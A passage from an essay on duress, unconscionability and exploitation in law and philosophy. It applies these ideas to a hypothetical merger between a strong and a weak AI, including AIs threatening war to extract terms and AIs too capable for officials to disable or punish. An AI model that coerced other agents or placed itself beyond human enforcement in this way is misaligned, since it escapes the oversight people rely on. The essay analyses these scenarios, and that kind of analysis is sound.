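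A party that merely lacks leverage can refuse the deal and carry on, as Dold could have done by keeping his shares in the tourism company. The commentary to section 208 of the Restatement therefore states that unequal bargaining power does not make a contract unconscionable, even if the weaker party bears more of the risk. Gross inequality can still help show that the weaker party had no real alternative.

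Even experienced businesspeople may have to accept a contract's terms out of necessity. In *Graham v Scissor-Tail* (1981), a prominent concert promoter had signed a contract that sent disputes to an arbitrator from the musicians' union. He knew the industry well, but he could not put on concerts without union musicians. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the arbitration clause because the arbitrator was too closely tied to the other party.

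Necessity is therefore a matter of degree and depends on what would happen to the weaker party if it refused. Times Travel would have gone out of business without its airline tickets. English law gave it no relief, but a Canadian court might have found inequality of bargaining power on the same facts and then considered whether giving up £1.2 million in commission was improvident. The weak AI in a value handshake would also have to rely on necessity, because it understands the terms as well as the strong AI does and does not trust the strong AI to advise it.

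### Remedies

Judges in England and Australia usually rescind an unconscionable contract. The Amadios had expected to be liable for up to $50,000, and the High Court could have held them to that amount. It cancelled the whole mortgage because they would not have signed at all if they had known the true state of the company.

American judges have more choices under section 2-302. They may refuse to enforce the contract, strike out a clause, or limit its effect so that the result is no longer unconscionable. The official comment recommends refusing to enforce the whole contract when unfairness runs throughout it. The section does not provide for damages, and American courts have mostly treated unconscionability as a defence for the weaker party when the stronger party sues.

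Striking out a clause works only if the rest of the contract makes sense without it. The majority in *Heller* could remove the arbitration clause because the law treats an agreement to arbitrate as a separate contract, so Heller could keep driving for Uber and sue in Ontario. If the clause was invalid, Côté would have preferred to delete only the reference to the International Chamber of Commerce's rules. Brown objected that the illegality lay in the combined effect of the whole provision rather than in any particular words. He thought her main proposal, making Uber advance the fees, was worse because it would add a term neither side had agreed to.

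Trimming a harsh term also gives the stronger party little reason to write a fair one. If a judge will at worst reduce the term to the most the law allows, a company loses nothing by asking for too much, and it gains whenever a customer does not sue. In *Armendariz v Foundation Health* (2000), the California Supreme Court refused to repair an arbitration agreement that bound employees but not their employer. The agreement had more than one unlawful term, which suggested that the employer was deliberately seeking an advantage.

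Courts sometimes rewrite the central term of a bargain. In *Jones v Star Credit* (1969), a New York couple on welfare had bought a freezer worth about $300 for $900, plus credit charges that took the total above $1,200. They had already paid more than $600. The judge reduced the price to the amount they had paid and let them keep the freezer. He could tell how excessive the $900 price was because other shops sold similar freezers.

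## Unfair bargains that leave both sides better off

A loan at ten times the usual interest rate can be worth taking if it saves the borrower's house. A court that cancels the loan interferes with a deal that both parties wanted and that left both better off than no deal would have. Philosophers call this mutually beneficial exploitation. They find it more puzzling than slavery or fraud, where the harm to the victim explains why they are wrong.

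The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and notes that a victim can gain from a deal but gain less than she would have from a fair one. This raises the question of why the deal should be compared with a fair one if the stronger party was free to make no deal at all.

### The nonworseness claim

Suppose a storm cuts off a town's electricity. A man from another state fills his van with generators and sells them in the town for $2,400 each, three times the usual price. His defence might run as follows:

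1. He could permissibly have stayed at home.
2. Each buyer is better off with a generator at that price than without one, and he is better off too.
3. The buyers consent, and he has not threatened or deceived them.
4. The sales harm nobody else.
5. Therefore, selling the generators cannot be morally worse than staying at home.

Alan Wertheimer called this conclusion the "nonworseness claim". If it is true, and staying at home is permissible, it is hard to see how the sales could be wrong. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has used this kind of reasoning to defend both price gouging and sweatshops, which at least give poor workers a job. Most writers on exploitation reject the claim, as Wertheimer did, but they disagree about what is wrong with the argument.

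One reply is that the stronger party is not permitted to walk away. This is plausible when a man is drowning near a boat, because most people think the boat's owner has a duty to rescue him. A blog post, *Exploitation, Social Justice*, suggests that, more generally, exploitation may be as bad as people think and neglect worse than they think. That would make everyone who could have driven generators to the town but did not at least as much to blame as the man who did, which few people believe. Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, describes the dilemma. If exploitation is wrong even when the victim consents to it to escape suffering, it may seem that people should leave others to suffer rather than exploit them. Avoiding that conclusion seems to require very demanding duties to help.

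Another reply is that the seller has a third option, selling at a fair price. In a familiar kind of example from the ethics of rescue, two children are trapped in a burning building, and a passer-by would have to risk her life to reach them. She may stay outside, but if she goes in and can carry out both children as easily as one, it would be wrong to leave one behind. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, similarly argues that sweatshop owners must pay a fair wage even though they had no duty to employ anyone.

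The seller can also comply with a conditional duty of this kind by staying at home, which is worse for the town. How serious this problem is depends on why he charges so much. If $1,200 would cover the generator, the journey and his time, he cannot say that a fair price would have been too great a sacrifice. If he would lose money at any price below $2,400, that price may not be excessive.

The example of the fire also shows that "worse" has two meanings. A passer-by who saves one child and leaves another behind does more good than one who stays outside, but only the rescuer does something wrong. Even so, nobody should stop her from going in on the grounds that she will leave a child behind. In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci (2019) similarly defends what he calls the "Reasonable View", that an employer can wrong workers by exploiting them even though outsiders should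 not prevent the arrangement. Wertheimer, too, separated how wrong exploitation is (its "moral weight") from what others may do about it (its "moral force").

This is the best answer to the nonworseness claim, but it does not show that any particular deal is exploitative. Richard argues in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* that defenders of low wages also rely on Wertheimer's idea that a price is exploitative when a defective market has pushed it away from its competitive level. A defender of sweatshops can therefore say that wages are low because many people want the jobs, and that more competition among employers would not raise them.

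Ferguson, in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, argues against most of the critics that unfairness cannot be what makes exploitation wrong, and that many of the standard examples are not wrong if the weaker party's consent is valid. People can normally agree to less than a fair share. For example, a woman who sells her car to her nephew for half its value has no complaint against him. Critics could answer that consent from someone in desperate need is different, but saying that it does not count at all would create a new problem for the people they want to protect.

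### Consent in dire need

Wertheimer gives two examples, which Kiener and Patterson quote, to support his view that the consent of desperate people should count. Nobody wants to have cancer, or to be unemployed and close to starvation. But someone who has cancer wants to be able to authorise surgery, and someone close to starvation wants to be able to accept a job she would otherwise refuse.

If the consent of people in desperate need did not count, a surgeon would be committing assault by operating on them, and a tug's captain would hesitate to tow a sinking ship because its owner could later refuse to pay.

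This is a strong argument against cancelling every contract made in dire need, but a weaker one for enforcing all the terms. The owner of a sinking ship needs to be able to promise enough to bring a tug, but he gains nothing from being able to promise ten times as much unless the rescue is so dangerous or expensive that no tug would come for less. A court can therefore treat his consent to the rescue as valid without holding him to the price, and courts that deal with rescues at sea have long done this.

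### Two rescues at sea

In August 1849 the *Richmond*, an American whaling ship with a nearly full cargo, ran onto rocks near the Bering Strait. Ice would close the sea within about twenty days, and the nearest safe port, in Hawaii, was 5,000 miles away. Three other whaling ships, the *Elizabeth Frith*, the *Panama* and the *Junior*, soon arrived with room for more oil. The *Richmond*'s captain asked his brother, the captain of the *Frith*, to take the *Richmond*'s crew on board and as much of the oil as he wanted. The captain of the *Junior* offered to take some of the oil too, but only if it was auctioned.

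They held the auction the next day. The *Frith*'s captain bid a dollar a barrel for as much as he needed, and the others bid 75 cents. The wreck went for $5. Nobody paid any money or kept accounts. The *Frith* and the *Panama* each took 700 or 800 barrels, along with a large quantity of whalebone. The *Richmond*'s owners later sued the owners of both ships.

The buyers' defence in *Post et al. v. Jones et al*, from the U.S. Supreme Court's December term of 1856, resembled the nonworseness claim. They said they had no duty to save the oil, and that selling it cheaply was better for everyone than losing it all. Justice Grier replied that the second argument "would justify every sale to a salvor", a person who saves property at sea. Maritime law rewards salvors even if they have no contract. Grier held that the auction was not a valid sale, because there was no market, money or competition,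 and one side had absolute power over the other.

The court treated the buyers as salvors and awarded them half the value of what they had saved, as of its arrival in Hawaii, plus payment for carrying the owners' half on to New York. Grier rejected an old rule of thumb that salvors of abandoned property should always get between a third and a half. He thought the reward should depend on the danger, the value of the property, the risk to life, and the skill, labour and time involved. Moving the oil had taken only a couple of days and involved little danger, but the distance justified a generous award. The buyers also said they had given up the chance to fill their ships with their own catch. Grier answered that this chance had been doubtful so late in the season, and that half the oil was fair compensation for it.

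The case is an imperfect example of exploitation by consent, because the captain was selling his employers' oil, not his own, and his life depended on the buyers.

In the English case of *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), a tug's captain refused to provide a rope to a ship in danger unless he was promised £1,000. The ship's captain agreed, but the court set the agreement aside and awarded £200. Lord Denning used the case in the Court of Appeal's *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy* (1974) to illustrate a rule from 1881. Under that rule, a court enforces a salvage agreement unless it is "manifestly unfair and unjust", in which case the court sets a fair price.

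Judges do not reduce every high price. In *Blackburn v. The Wellington* (1891), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California upheld a towing contract although the judge thought the amount was "undoubtedly too large". The *Wellington* was in no immediate danger, and its captain could have used the lighthouse to summon a tug from the Columbia River. In 1896, a judge of the Exchequer Court of Canada said he would always be inclined to set aside a contract for excessive payment that rescuers had extorted from a ship in distress. Necessity is easier to recognise when a ship is sinking than in other contracts, where it is hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining weakness.

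### Why rescuers still come

Suppose a ship and its cargo, together worth £100,000, will be lost unless the only tug within reach tows them to port. The job will cost the tug's owner £2,000 in fuel, time and risk of damage. The tug's captain demands £90,000, and the ship's captain accepts because this saves £10,000.

If courts enforce the agreement, the tug rescues the ship and the tug's owner collects £90,000. If courts cancel such agreements and award nothing, a captain who knows this will leave the ship to sink. If they reduce the price to £12,000, the tug's owner still makes £10,000 more than he would if his captain sailed away, so the rescue goes ahead. The captain has no reason to demand more because a court would not enforce it.

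The award has to cover the cost of keeping a tug ready as well as the cost of the rescue itself. If it costs £100,000 a year to keep the tug ready, and the tug makes twenty rescues a year, each rescue has to contribute £5,000. If each rescue also costs £2,000 to carry out, an award of £2,000 would be enough to persuade the owner of a tug already there to help, but nobody would station a tug there. Awards therefore have to average at least £7,000. If they were lower and tugs came anyway, shipowners would also have less reason to keep their ships in good repair, since somebody else would bear part of the cost of a rescue.

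Wertheimer offered a similar argument for limiting what a monopolist can charge. A lone rescuer who is forbidden to demand an exorbitant price might offer a reasonable one instead. The argument fails in a highly competitive market, where sellers cannot afford to charge less. If many people are driving generators to the town and the price is still $2,400, fewer generators will probably arrive if the price is capped at $1,000.

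Re-pricing therefore avoids Horton's dilemma, but only if the rescuer will still act at the lower price. It also may not undo the whole wrong. *What do we owe the victims of exploitation?* argues that redistributing the gain is not enough, because exploitation also damages relationships. This is reasonable for employers and workers, but it matters less for two shipowners who may never meet again.

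### Four measures of a fair price

A court that replaces a price needs a way to choose the new one. The rescue saves £100,000 and costs £2,000, so the gain is £98,000. The cost of keeping the tug ready does not reduce this gain, because the tug's owner has already paid it. The table compares the captain's demand with four possible measures of a fair price. The £5,000 reward in the second measure and the 20% minimum in the last are only illustrations.

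| Measure | Price | Shipowner's gain | Tug owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain's demand | £90,000 | £10,000 | £88,000 |
| Hypothetical competitive market | £7,000 | £93,000 | £5,000 |
| Cost (£7,000) plus a reasonable reward (£5,000) | £12,000 | £88,000 | £10,000 |
| Equal division of the gain | £51,000 | £49,000 | £49,000 |
| At least 20% of the gain for the shipowner | £80,400 at most | £19,600 at least | £78,400 at most |

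The demand is too high by every measure, but the alternatives range from £7,000 to £80,400.

For Wertheimer, a fair price is what informed people under no unusual pressure would pay in a hypothetical competitive market, where they could choose among several sellers. In the tug example, competition would eventually bring the price down to £7,000, the full cost of providing the service. John Locke had a similar idea in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town with a famine, because everyone there paid the higher price, but that it would be unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100.

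In *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, Kuyumcuoğlu reports the philosopher Ruth Sample's objection that this measure is too conservative. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy may illustrate her concern. A worker produces $10 an hour for her employer, needs $2 to survive and is paid $3, so the employer gets $7 of the $8 gain. If enough people are looking for work, the wage in a perfectly competitive market might also be $3, and hers would not count as unfair by this measure.

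Cost plus a reasonable reward is close to what courts award for salvage. Here it gives £12,000, including a £5,000 reward that is a matter of judgment. Judges can set the reward with some consistency by comparing earlier awards. The measure also allows for dangerous or unusual rescues, for which there may be no market price.

Equal division would raise the worker's wage to $6, which seems a better result than $3. But it works badly when one party needs the deal desperately, because the more that party stands to lose, the more it has to pay. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a lost hiker pays $1,000 for a bottle of water in the desert. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9% of the gain, so equal division would imply that she is exploiting the seller and would raise the price to about $500,000. It would likewise set the tug's fair price at £51,000, more than seven times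 what a competitive market would charge.

A minimum share rules out only the most extreme terms and does not set a price. A court that reduced the tug's demand only to the maximum allowed would still award £80,400. The rule would also allow the sale of water for $1,000, since the hiker gets far more than 20% of the gain. Philosophers who want the weaker party to receive "enough" have usually meant something other than a minimum share of the gain. Sample and Jeremy Snyder hold that a deal should leave people able to meet their basic needs. This standard can be too demanding when two very poor people trade with each other, and it does not protect a rich person who sells a yacht for far too little.

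### When there are only two parties

The hypothetical market is the first measure to fail when there are two parties and no market. A judge can imagine several tugs near the sinking ship because towing is a familiar service that other people provide. If the parties are unique, the judge has to invent competitors, and nothing about the parties shows which side should get them. The price depends on that choice. A tow falls to £2,000 if there are many idle tugs and one ship, but rises towards £100,000 if there is one tug and many sinking ships.

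Cost plus a reasonable reward fails more gradually. A judge can still work out what each party gives up by making the deal, but has no standard for a reasonable reward without earlier awards or a usual rate of profit. Only the gain remains once the parties have recovered their costs, so setting a reward means deciding how to share that gain.

Equal division and a minimum share can be applied knowing only the total to be divided and each party's fallback, meaning what it would have without an agreement, so they still work even for a merger of two AIs. Unlike Nash's solution, they require the parties to measure their gains on a common scale. All three take the fallbacks as given.

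The encyclopedia uses the sale of a phone to illustrate the difficulty. The buyer would pay at most $200 and the seller would accept no less than $100, so Nash's solution sets the price at $150 if each side's gain rises in proportion to the money. But the seller would accept as little as $100 only because a burglar has emptied her hotel room and she needs cash at once. With more time, she might have sold the phone for as much as $1,000.

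Hillel Steiner thinks exploitation occurs when, and only when, an earlier injustice lets one party gain more, and leaves the other with less, than they otherwise would have. Zwolinski disagrees. If an arsonist burns down a house and a builder charges the normal price to rebuild it, he argues, the builder profits from an injustice but exploits nobody. And someone who gets lost in the desert through her own bad planning is still exploited if her rescuer demands everything she owns.

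Zwolinski's examples show that an unjust history is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation, but it can still make a fallback a poor starting point for dividing the gain. But a court cannot always correct the fallback. If it assumed that the phone's owner could wait for a better offer, her lowest price would probably be well above $200, and there would be no gain to divide. Cancelling the sale for that reason would leave her without the cash she needs.

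## Agreements between parties with no court above them

The shipowners who fought over the *Richmond*'s oil had a court that could overrule their bargain. Duress and unconscionability depend on such a court, which can apply them only under three conditions. The parties must already have rights, so that a judge can tell a wrongful threat from hard bargaining. The judge must be able to refuse to enforce the agreement. There must also be an earlier position to restore, or at least someone to compensate. Rival states have no reliable judge, and rival superintelligences might lack all three conditions.

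Without settled rights, most of the law of duress cannot be applied. The Restatement's first list consists largely of threats to commit crimes or torts or to start legal proceedings, and none of these exists without law. Elhauge's idea of a contrived threat still applies, because it does not refer to anyone's rights. Unconscionability remains more usable than duress, because an observer can still see that one party had little choice but to agree and that the other took nearly all of the gain. But the size of the gain depends on what each party is assumed to get without an agreement, and without rights there is no obvious reason to prefer one assumption to another.

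Calling an agreement invalid has less effect without a judge. A court that finds duress refuses to enforce the agreement for the party that made the threat, but a party strong enough to enforce it alone does not need the court. A finding of duress can still matter to a weaker party deciding whether to keep its promise once the pressure lifts, and to outsiders deciding whether to respect the result. If there is no earlier position to restore, an objection is useful only before the parties carry out the agreement.

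### Hobbes on promises made from fear

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that promises made from fear bind even where there is no court. In *Part I* of *Leviathan* (1651), he describes a "condition of meer Nature" in which people have no common ruler. Everyone judges their own dangers and has a right to use anything that may keep them alive, including other people's bodies, so a captor who threatens to kill a prisoner does not wrong him. If the prisoner promises a ransom and the captor trusts him to pay it, Hobbes thinks the prisoner must pay. A weaker prince who accepts a disadvantageous peace out of fear must also keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. Even a man who promises money to a thief owes it until the civil law releases him.

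Hobbes gives two reasons for treating a prisoner's promise to pay a ransom as binding. The ransom is an exchange in which the prisoner gets his life and the captor gets money. And where no law forbids paying a ransom, nothing makes the promise invalid. Hobbes reasons that people may lawfully promise, out of fear, to do anything they may lawfully do without a promise, and that they cannot lawfully break a lawful promise.

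Hobbes recognises exceptions. If both sides promise to act later, the agreement becomes void once a new and reasonable suspicion arises, because whoever acts first may put himself in an enemy's power. A promise to pay ransom escapes this rule because the captor has already kept his side by sparing the prisoner. A promise not to defend oneself against force is always void, because people give up rights only to protect their lives. This exception might not protect a weak AI that cared about thumbtacks and not about its own survival, since it could gain from disappearing.

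Hobbes is right that fear does not make a promise involuntary, and English judges later took the same view of duress. But the club owner in Slander also acts voluntarily, and most people think the owner's consent is invalid, so Hobbes still has to explain how the captor gains a right to the money. Pufendorf thought that a wrongdoer could be unfit to acquire a right, but in Hobbes's theory the captor has done nothing wrong. Anyone who thinks that killing a prisoner is wrong even where no law forbids it can reject the argument at that point.

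Hobbes also compares breaking a promise to contradicting oneself in a debate, since the person undoes what he had voluntarily done. But a freed prisoner who doesn't pay his ransom has not contradicted anything he believed. Hobbes says that promises get their strength from fear of the consequences of breaking them, which makes keeping a promise prudent, and only as long as somebody can punish a breach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later passage in which he says that covenants become valid only once a civil power can compel people to keep them. That is hard to reconcile with his view that a promise of ransom is binding, unless he meant only promises that neither side has yet performed.

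A better argument for Hobbes's conclusion is that prisoners benefit from being able to bind themselves. If an army will take prisoners anyway, it has less reason to spare those whose promises are worthless. Wertheimer's argument about consent in dire need has the same form. The argument does not justify holding people to promises made to a kidnapper who takes them only for ransom, because he would take fewer people if their promises were worthless. It therefore supports treating a promise as binding when it ends a war that would have happened anyway, but not when someone made a threat in order to extract it.

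In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes argues that treating promises made from fear as void would undermine government. People who set up a sovereign by agreement do so because they fear one another, and people who submit to a conqueror do so because they fear him. If fear made promises void, neither group would have to obey.

Contract law avoids this conclusion by distinguishing fear of the other party from fear of something else, as the trial court did in the case of Leffmann's Picasso. The distinction is less clear for the founders of Hobbes's state, who make their agreement with the people they fear. Still, none of them has to threaten the others to get a larger share, and they all give up the same right. Much the same would be true of two AIs that disarmed on equal terms because they feared each other, but not of an AI that demanded 90% of everything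 in exchange for peace.

### Locke's reply

John Locke thought that people had rights before they had governments. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he imagines a robber who breaks into a house, holds a dagger to the owner's throat and makes him sign over his estate. Locke argues that the robber gains no title to the estate, and that an unjust conqueror gains none from a nation's submission either. He adds that having more followers, if anything, makes the offence worse.

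Locke says that promises extorted by wrongful force "bind not at all". A man still owns a horse taken from him by force. In the same way, someone who extorts a promise must release the victim from it at once, and if he does not, the victim may choose whether to keep it. Speaking the words himself does not bind the victim, just as a man who hands his purse to an armed thief has not given it away. Because the victim may choose, the promise is closer to a voidable contract than to a void one.

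Locke's central argument is that a promise extracted by violating the law of nature cannot bind, because the duty to keep promises comes from that same law. This explains why the threat matters, but it assumes natural rights that Hobbes denies. It also requires a way to decide who is in the wrong. Locke allows a conqueror who fought a just war to claim compensation and hold power over the lives of those who fought unjustly, though not to take everything their children would inherit. Two AIs that recognised no common rights could each call the other the aggressor.

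Locke admits that conquered people have no court on earth. They may "appeal to heaven", which in practice means fighting, if they are sure that they are right and that the cause is worth what they may lose. Their descendants keep the same right. Not being bound by a promise that a conqueror forced from them therefore helps only if somebody survives who can act on it. A weak AI would have to act before handing over its assets.

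Immanuel Kant's position lies between those of Hobbes and Locke. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought people could have rights without a state, but only provisional ones, because no judge could settle disputes about them with authority. He concluded that each person may force others to join a common legal order. A strong AI could not use this argument to defend a forced merger, because Kant was justifying a legal order that makes everyone's rights secure, and the merger eliminates one party before any judge has decided what it is owed.

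### Two baselines that need no law

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan tried to find a starting point for agreements without first assuming a set of rights. He began with anarchy, in which people divide their effort between producing things, taking them from others and guarding them, which results in a "natural distribution" of what each person can hold. As Econlib explains, people then negotiate a constitutional contract from this position. It includes a "disarmament contract", in which everyone agrees to stop preying on one another. Because the contract requires unanimous agreement, Buchanan does not need natural law to justify it.

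The terms of such agreements can be very unequal. Buchanan accepted that the weak might agree to work for the strong in return for a little more than they could keep under anarchy, and he compared this arrangement to a contract of slavery.

The philosopher David Gauthier rejected this starting point in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Locke had allowed people to take land from the commons if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier adapted this into a proviso that forbids people to improve their own position through dealings that worsen someone else's. Under his test, one party worsens another's position by leaving the other worse off than they could have expected to be in the first party's absence. The proviso bars parties from using gains from coercion as part of their starting position in a bargain.

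Read literally, Gauthier's comparison has the same problem as Frankfurt's, because without the strong AI the weak one might have had everything. Gauthier reduces the problem by letting people keep what they use themselves, provided they did not take it from anyone. If both AIs acquired their resources this way, his baseline in the worked example is roughly peaceful coexistence, which gives the strong AI 0.70 and the weak one 0.20.

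Buchanan's baseline, the natural distribution, depends on whether either side would gain by fighting. If war would destroy 0.30 of the total, an armed peace can last, and the natural distribution matches Gauthier's baseline. If war would destroy only 0.10, the strong AI attacks, which gives it 0.11 more than peace would and leaves the weak AI with 0.11 less. Gauthier's proviso forbids gaining in this way by making another party worse off. If war has already broken out and neither side can stop it, the natural distribution is what each can expect from fighting.

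| Baseline | Strong and weak AI's fallbacks | Result if they divide the gain equally | Does a 90-10 merger leave both better off than the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, with a lasting armed peace | 0.70 and 0.20 | 0.75 and 0.25 | No |
| Buchanan, with a war that destroys 0.30 | 0.63 and 0.07 | 0.78 and 0.22 | Yes |
| Buchanan, with a war that destroys 0.10 | 0.81 and 0.09 | 0.86 and 0.14 | Yes |
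| Gauthier, in all three situations | 0.70 and 0.20 | 0.75 and 0.25 | No |

Buchanan's baseline is useful for predicting what the parties would accept. Hartmut Kliemt's foreword to the Liberty Fund edition of *The Limits of Liberty* describes the book as showing how agreement might lead "from a natural equilibrium to a political one". The baseline is a much weaker test of fairness, because it gives a better starting point to an AI that can conquer its rival with little loss. Nozick's slave owner benefits in the same way if the baseline is what usually happens.

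Gauthier objected that agreements based on coercion do not last. He imagined masters who free their slaves in return for continued service, which spares both sides the use of force. Once the force is gone, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving. This is a good argument against agreements that the weaker party must keep performing, but not against a completed merger, because the successor carries out the terms and the weaker AI cannot stop it.

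Gauthier also conceded that when parties are unequal and one gains by coercing the other, his theory gives that party no reason to refrain. His proviso is the better standard for judging the terms, but it would not persuade a strong AI that expected to gain from war.

### Treaties made under threat

States have developed a rule on duress even though they have no court reliably above them. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers it in two articles. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by coercing the state's representative. In a well-known example from March 1939, Hitler and Göring threatened the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, in Berlin until he signed away his country's independence. They also threatened to bomb Prague, which was a threat against the state itself.

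Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers threats against the state itself. It voids a treaty that one state obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. For centuries international law had been closer to Hobbes, who held that promises made out of fear can be binding. States could lawfully go to war, so a defeated state had to keep the peace terms it had signed. A rule like Article 52 made sense only after states had given up the general right to go to war, which they did in stages between 1919 and 1945.

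The rule on coerced treaties in Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is stricter than duress in contract law. A coerced treaty is void rather than voidable, even if its terms are fair. The victim does not lose its objection by waiting or by appearing to accept the treaty, and no one can save the treaty by deleting its worst clauses. But the article covers only unlawful force, so a state that defeats an attacker in self-defence may still be able to impose peace terms, much like Locke's just conqueror.

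At the Vienna conference in 1968, nineteen states, most of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America, proposed defining force to include economic and political pressure. They argued that a powerful country could control a newly independent one by strangling its economy. Western states replied that the definition was too vague and would let governments escape treaties they regretted, since economic pressure is part of ordinary negotiation. The sponsors did not press their proposal to a vote, and the conference adopted a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion in the making of treaties. The declaration does not itself make a treaty void.

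The UK Supreme Court drew a similar line between economic pressure and violence in the Ukraine case. The objection to including economic pressure is serious, and it resembles Lord Hodge's concern about certainty. But the resulting rule does not protect a country that would collapse without its neighbour's trade.

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties works because states have already agreed that most uses of force are unlawful. It does not guarantee them a judge, because the International Court of Justice can usually hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In a 1973 dispute between the United Kingdom and Iceland, the court said that an agreement made under the threat or use of force is void, but it found no evidence for Iceland's vague complaint of coercion. Where no court can act, other states may still refuse to recognise the treaty. The Convention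 also provides for restoring the earlier position as far as possible. States can attempt this because a coerced state usually still exists.

### AIs as contracting parties

Legal scholars have begun to ask whether AIs could make contracts themselves, mostly in dealings with humans. Linarelli (2019), in *Artificial general intelligence and contract*, considers an AI that contracts on its own behalf rather than as an agent for a person or company. He starts from contract law's objective standard, under which judges decide whether people have made a contract from what they said and did, without needing to know their private thoughts. An AI could therefore behave like a contracting party even if nobody knew what was going on inside it. But the law must first recognise it as a person able to contract, and Linarelli accepts that contract law may be unable to settle this. His approach could help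 to settle the parties' rights by letting an AI hold rights under a contract, but it would not create a court with power over the parties or an earlier position to which they could be restored.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein go further and propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for torts. They want to prevent war between humans and AIs that match human abilities but have different goals. In their model, each side can attack or leave the other alone. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves it with nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

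Enforceable contracts change the incentives by making a long series of small trades possible. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized. The model gives later gains the same value as earlier ones. If the parties value later gains less, more trades are required.

Tort rights matter because they limit what the parties could otherwise do to each other. Salib and Goldstein point out that if humans were free to destroy AIs, any offer humans made them would be much more like a threat than a bargain. Under their proposal, both sides would have settled rights, and courts would resolve disputes over ordinary trades. But they do not think courts could enforce an agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other. If an AI broke the agreement and won, there would be no functioning court left, and perhaps nobody to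 bring the case.

A merger between AIs that could overpower the courts raises the same problem. It also ends the series of trades that the model depends on. Before any merger, trade could still improve the weak AI's fallback, but only while the weak AI had something the strong AI wanted.

Some theorists of international relations think law has little effect on powerful states because nobody can enforce it. Salib and Goldstein reply that companies, judges and police officers do not live in anarchy, and that legal rights can help both sides coordinate by signalling that each intends to cooperate. Two AIs that answered to no government would be much closer to anarchy. Agreed rights could still help them if each preferred to keep the peace as long as it expected the other to do so.

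In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AIs to use contracts and courts as they take on more complicated work. An AI that bought market data, for example, might want to sue a seller that failed to deliver it. AIs lack legal personality and standing, so Kolt suggests they might act through people, whom they can already hire on several online platforms.

Kolt also expects AIs to write, interpret and enforce law. An AI judge could provide the missing power to refuse enforcement, and might understand a bargain between superintelligences that no human could follow. But AIs that can influence the laws governing them could make those laws more lenient. If the stronger party could shape the law or choose the judge, it would in effect be deciding its own case.

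Any judge would also need a way to make the parties obey. Officials could try to disable or modify an AI that broke the law, or confiscate its assets, but Kolt warns that this may be impossible if the AI is more capable than they are. The threat of punishment might not deter it either. He considers designing AIs to treat the law as a standard for their own conduct, even when nobody can punish them. Such an AI might refuse to make an extortionate demand, but nobody knows whether developers can reliably build one.

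Even if AIs had new legal rights and AI judges heard their disputes, no court could restore the parties to their earlier positions after a completed merger, and the weaker AI would no longer be there to receive damages instead.

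## Would duress or unconscionability invalidate a power-weighted merger?

No judge could undo a completed merger, but a judge might stop one that the parties had agreed to but not yet carried out. Suppose the weak AI promises to merge on 90-10 terms, changes its mind, and asks a neutral judge to release it. Suppose also that the judge treats both AIs as able to make contracts, and holds that each has a right to what it has in peace and no right to attack the other. Without these assumptions, most of the law of duress would not apply. The verdicts below are predictions by analogy with cases about banks, ships and shops.

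The outcome depends on why the weak AI agreed. The table compares five versions of the merger. Unless a version changes them, the figures come from the worked example: 0.70 for the strong AI and 0.20 for the weak one in peace, 0.63 and 0.07 in war, and 0.90 and 0.10 after the merger.

| Version | England | Canada | Australia | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threatened war: peace is possible, but the strong party threatens to attack | Voidable | Voidable | Voidable | A threat of violence is duress |
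| 2. Unavoidable war: war is the only alternative, and neither party caused it | Probably binding | Probably unconscionable | Probably binding | Nobody made a threat, and only Canadian courts are likely to act on necessity and an excessive gain alone |
| 3. Removed alternatives: the strong party first took away the weak party's other options | Perhaps voidable, if it used wrongful means | Probably unconscionable | Uncertain | The strong party created the weakness from which it profits |
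| 4. Silent calculation: nobody threatens, but both compute who would win | Same as version 1 or 2 | Same as version 1 or 2 | Same as version 1 or 2 | It depends on whether the strong party would choose to attack after a refusal |
| 5. Unchecked forecast: the weak party cannot check the strong party's estimate of the odds | Voidable if the strong party culpably exploited this | Probably unconscionable | Voidable unless the strong party shows that the terms are fair | The weak party cannot judge its own interests |

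### Threatened war

If the two AIs could live in peace but the strong one threatens to attack unless the weak one merges with it, that is duress in all three countries. The Ukraine case suggests that English courts would treat a threat of war as illegitimate even between states. Australian courts disagree about whether a lawful threat can be duress, but a threat to attack meets even the New South Wales requirement of unlawful conduct.

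The weak AI can plead duress even though it made a calm and sensible choice. In *Thorne v Kennedy*, the High Court of Australia quoted the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1918 that it is always in the interest of a party under duress to choose "the lesser of two evils". The weak AI does this when it takes 0.10 instead of 0.07. It may also have wanted to use resources more efficiently, but a threat of violence only has to be one of the victim's reasons for agreeing.

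The law is stricter with the strong AI here than some of the philosophical tests are. If war would destroy only 0.10 of the total, the strong AI would profit from attacking. Under Armstrong's model, the proposal is then an offer, and Elhauge would not call the threat contrived. A court would still find duress, because the threatened act is itself a wrong. Similarly, a trader who would profit from burning down a rival's shop cannot enforce the rival's promise to pay him not to. The legal result is better, but it depends on the assumption that the weak AI has a right not to be attacked.

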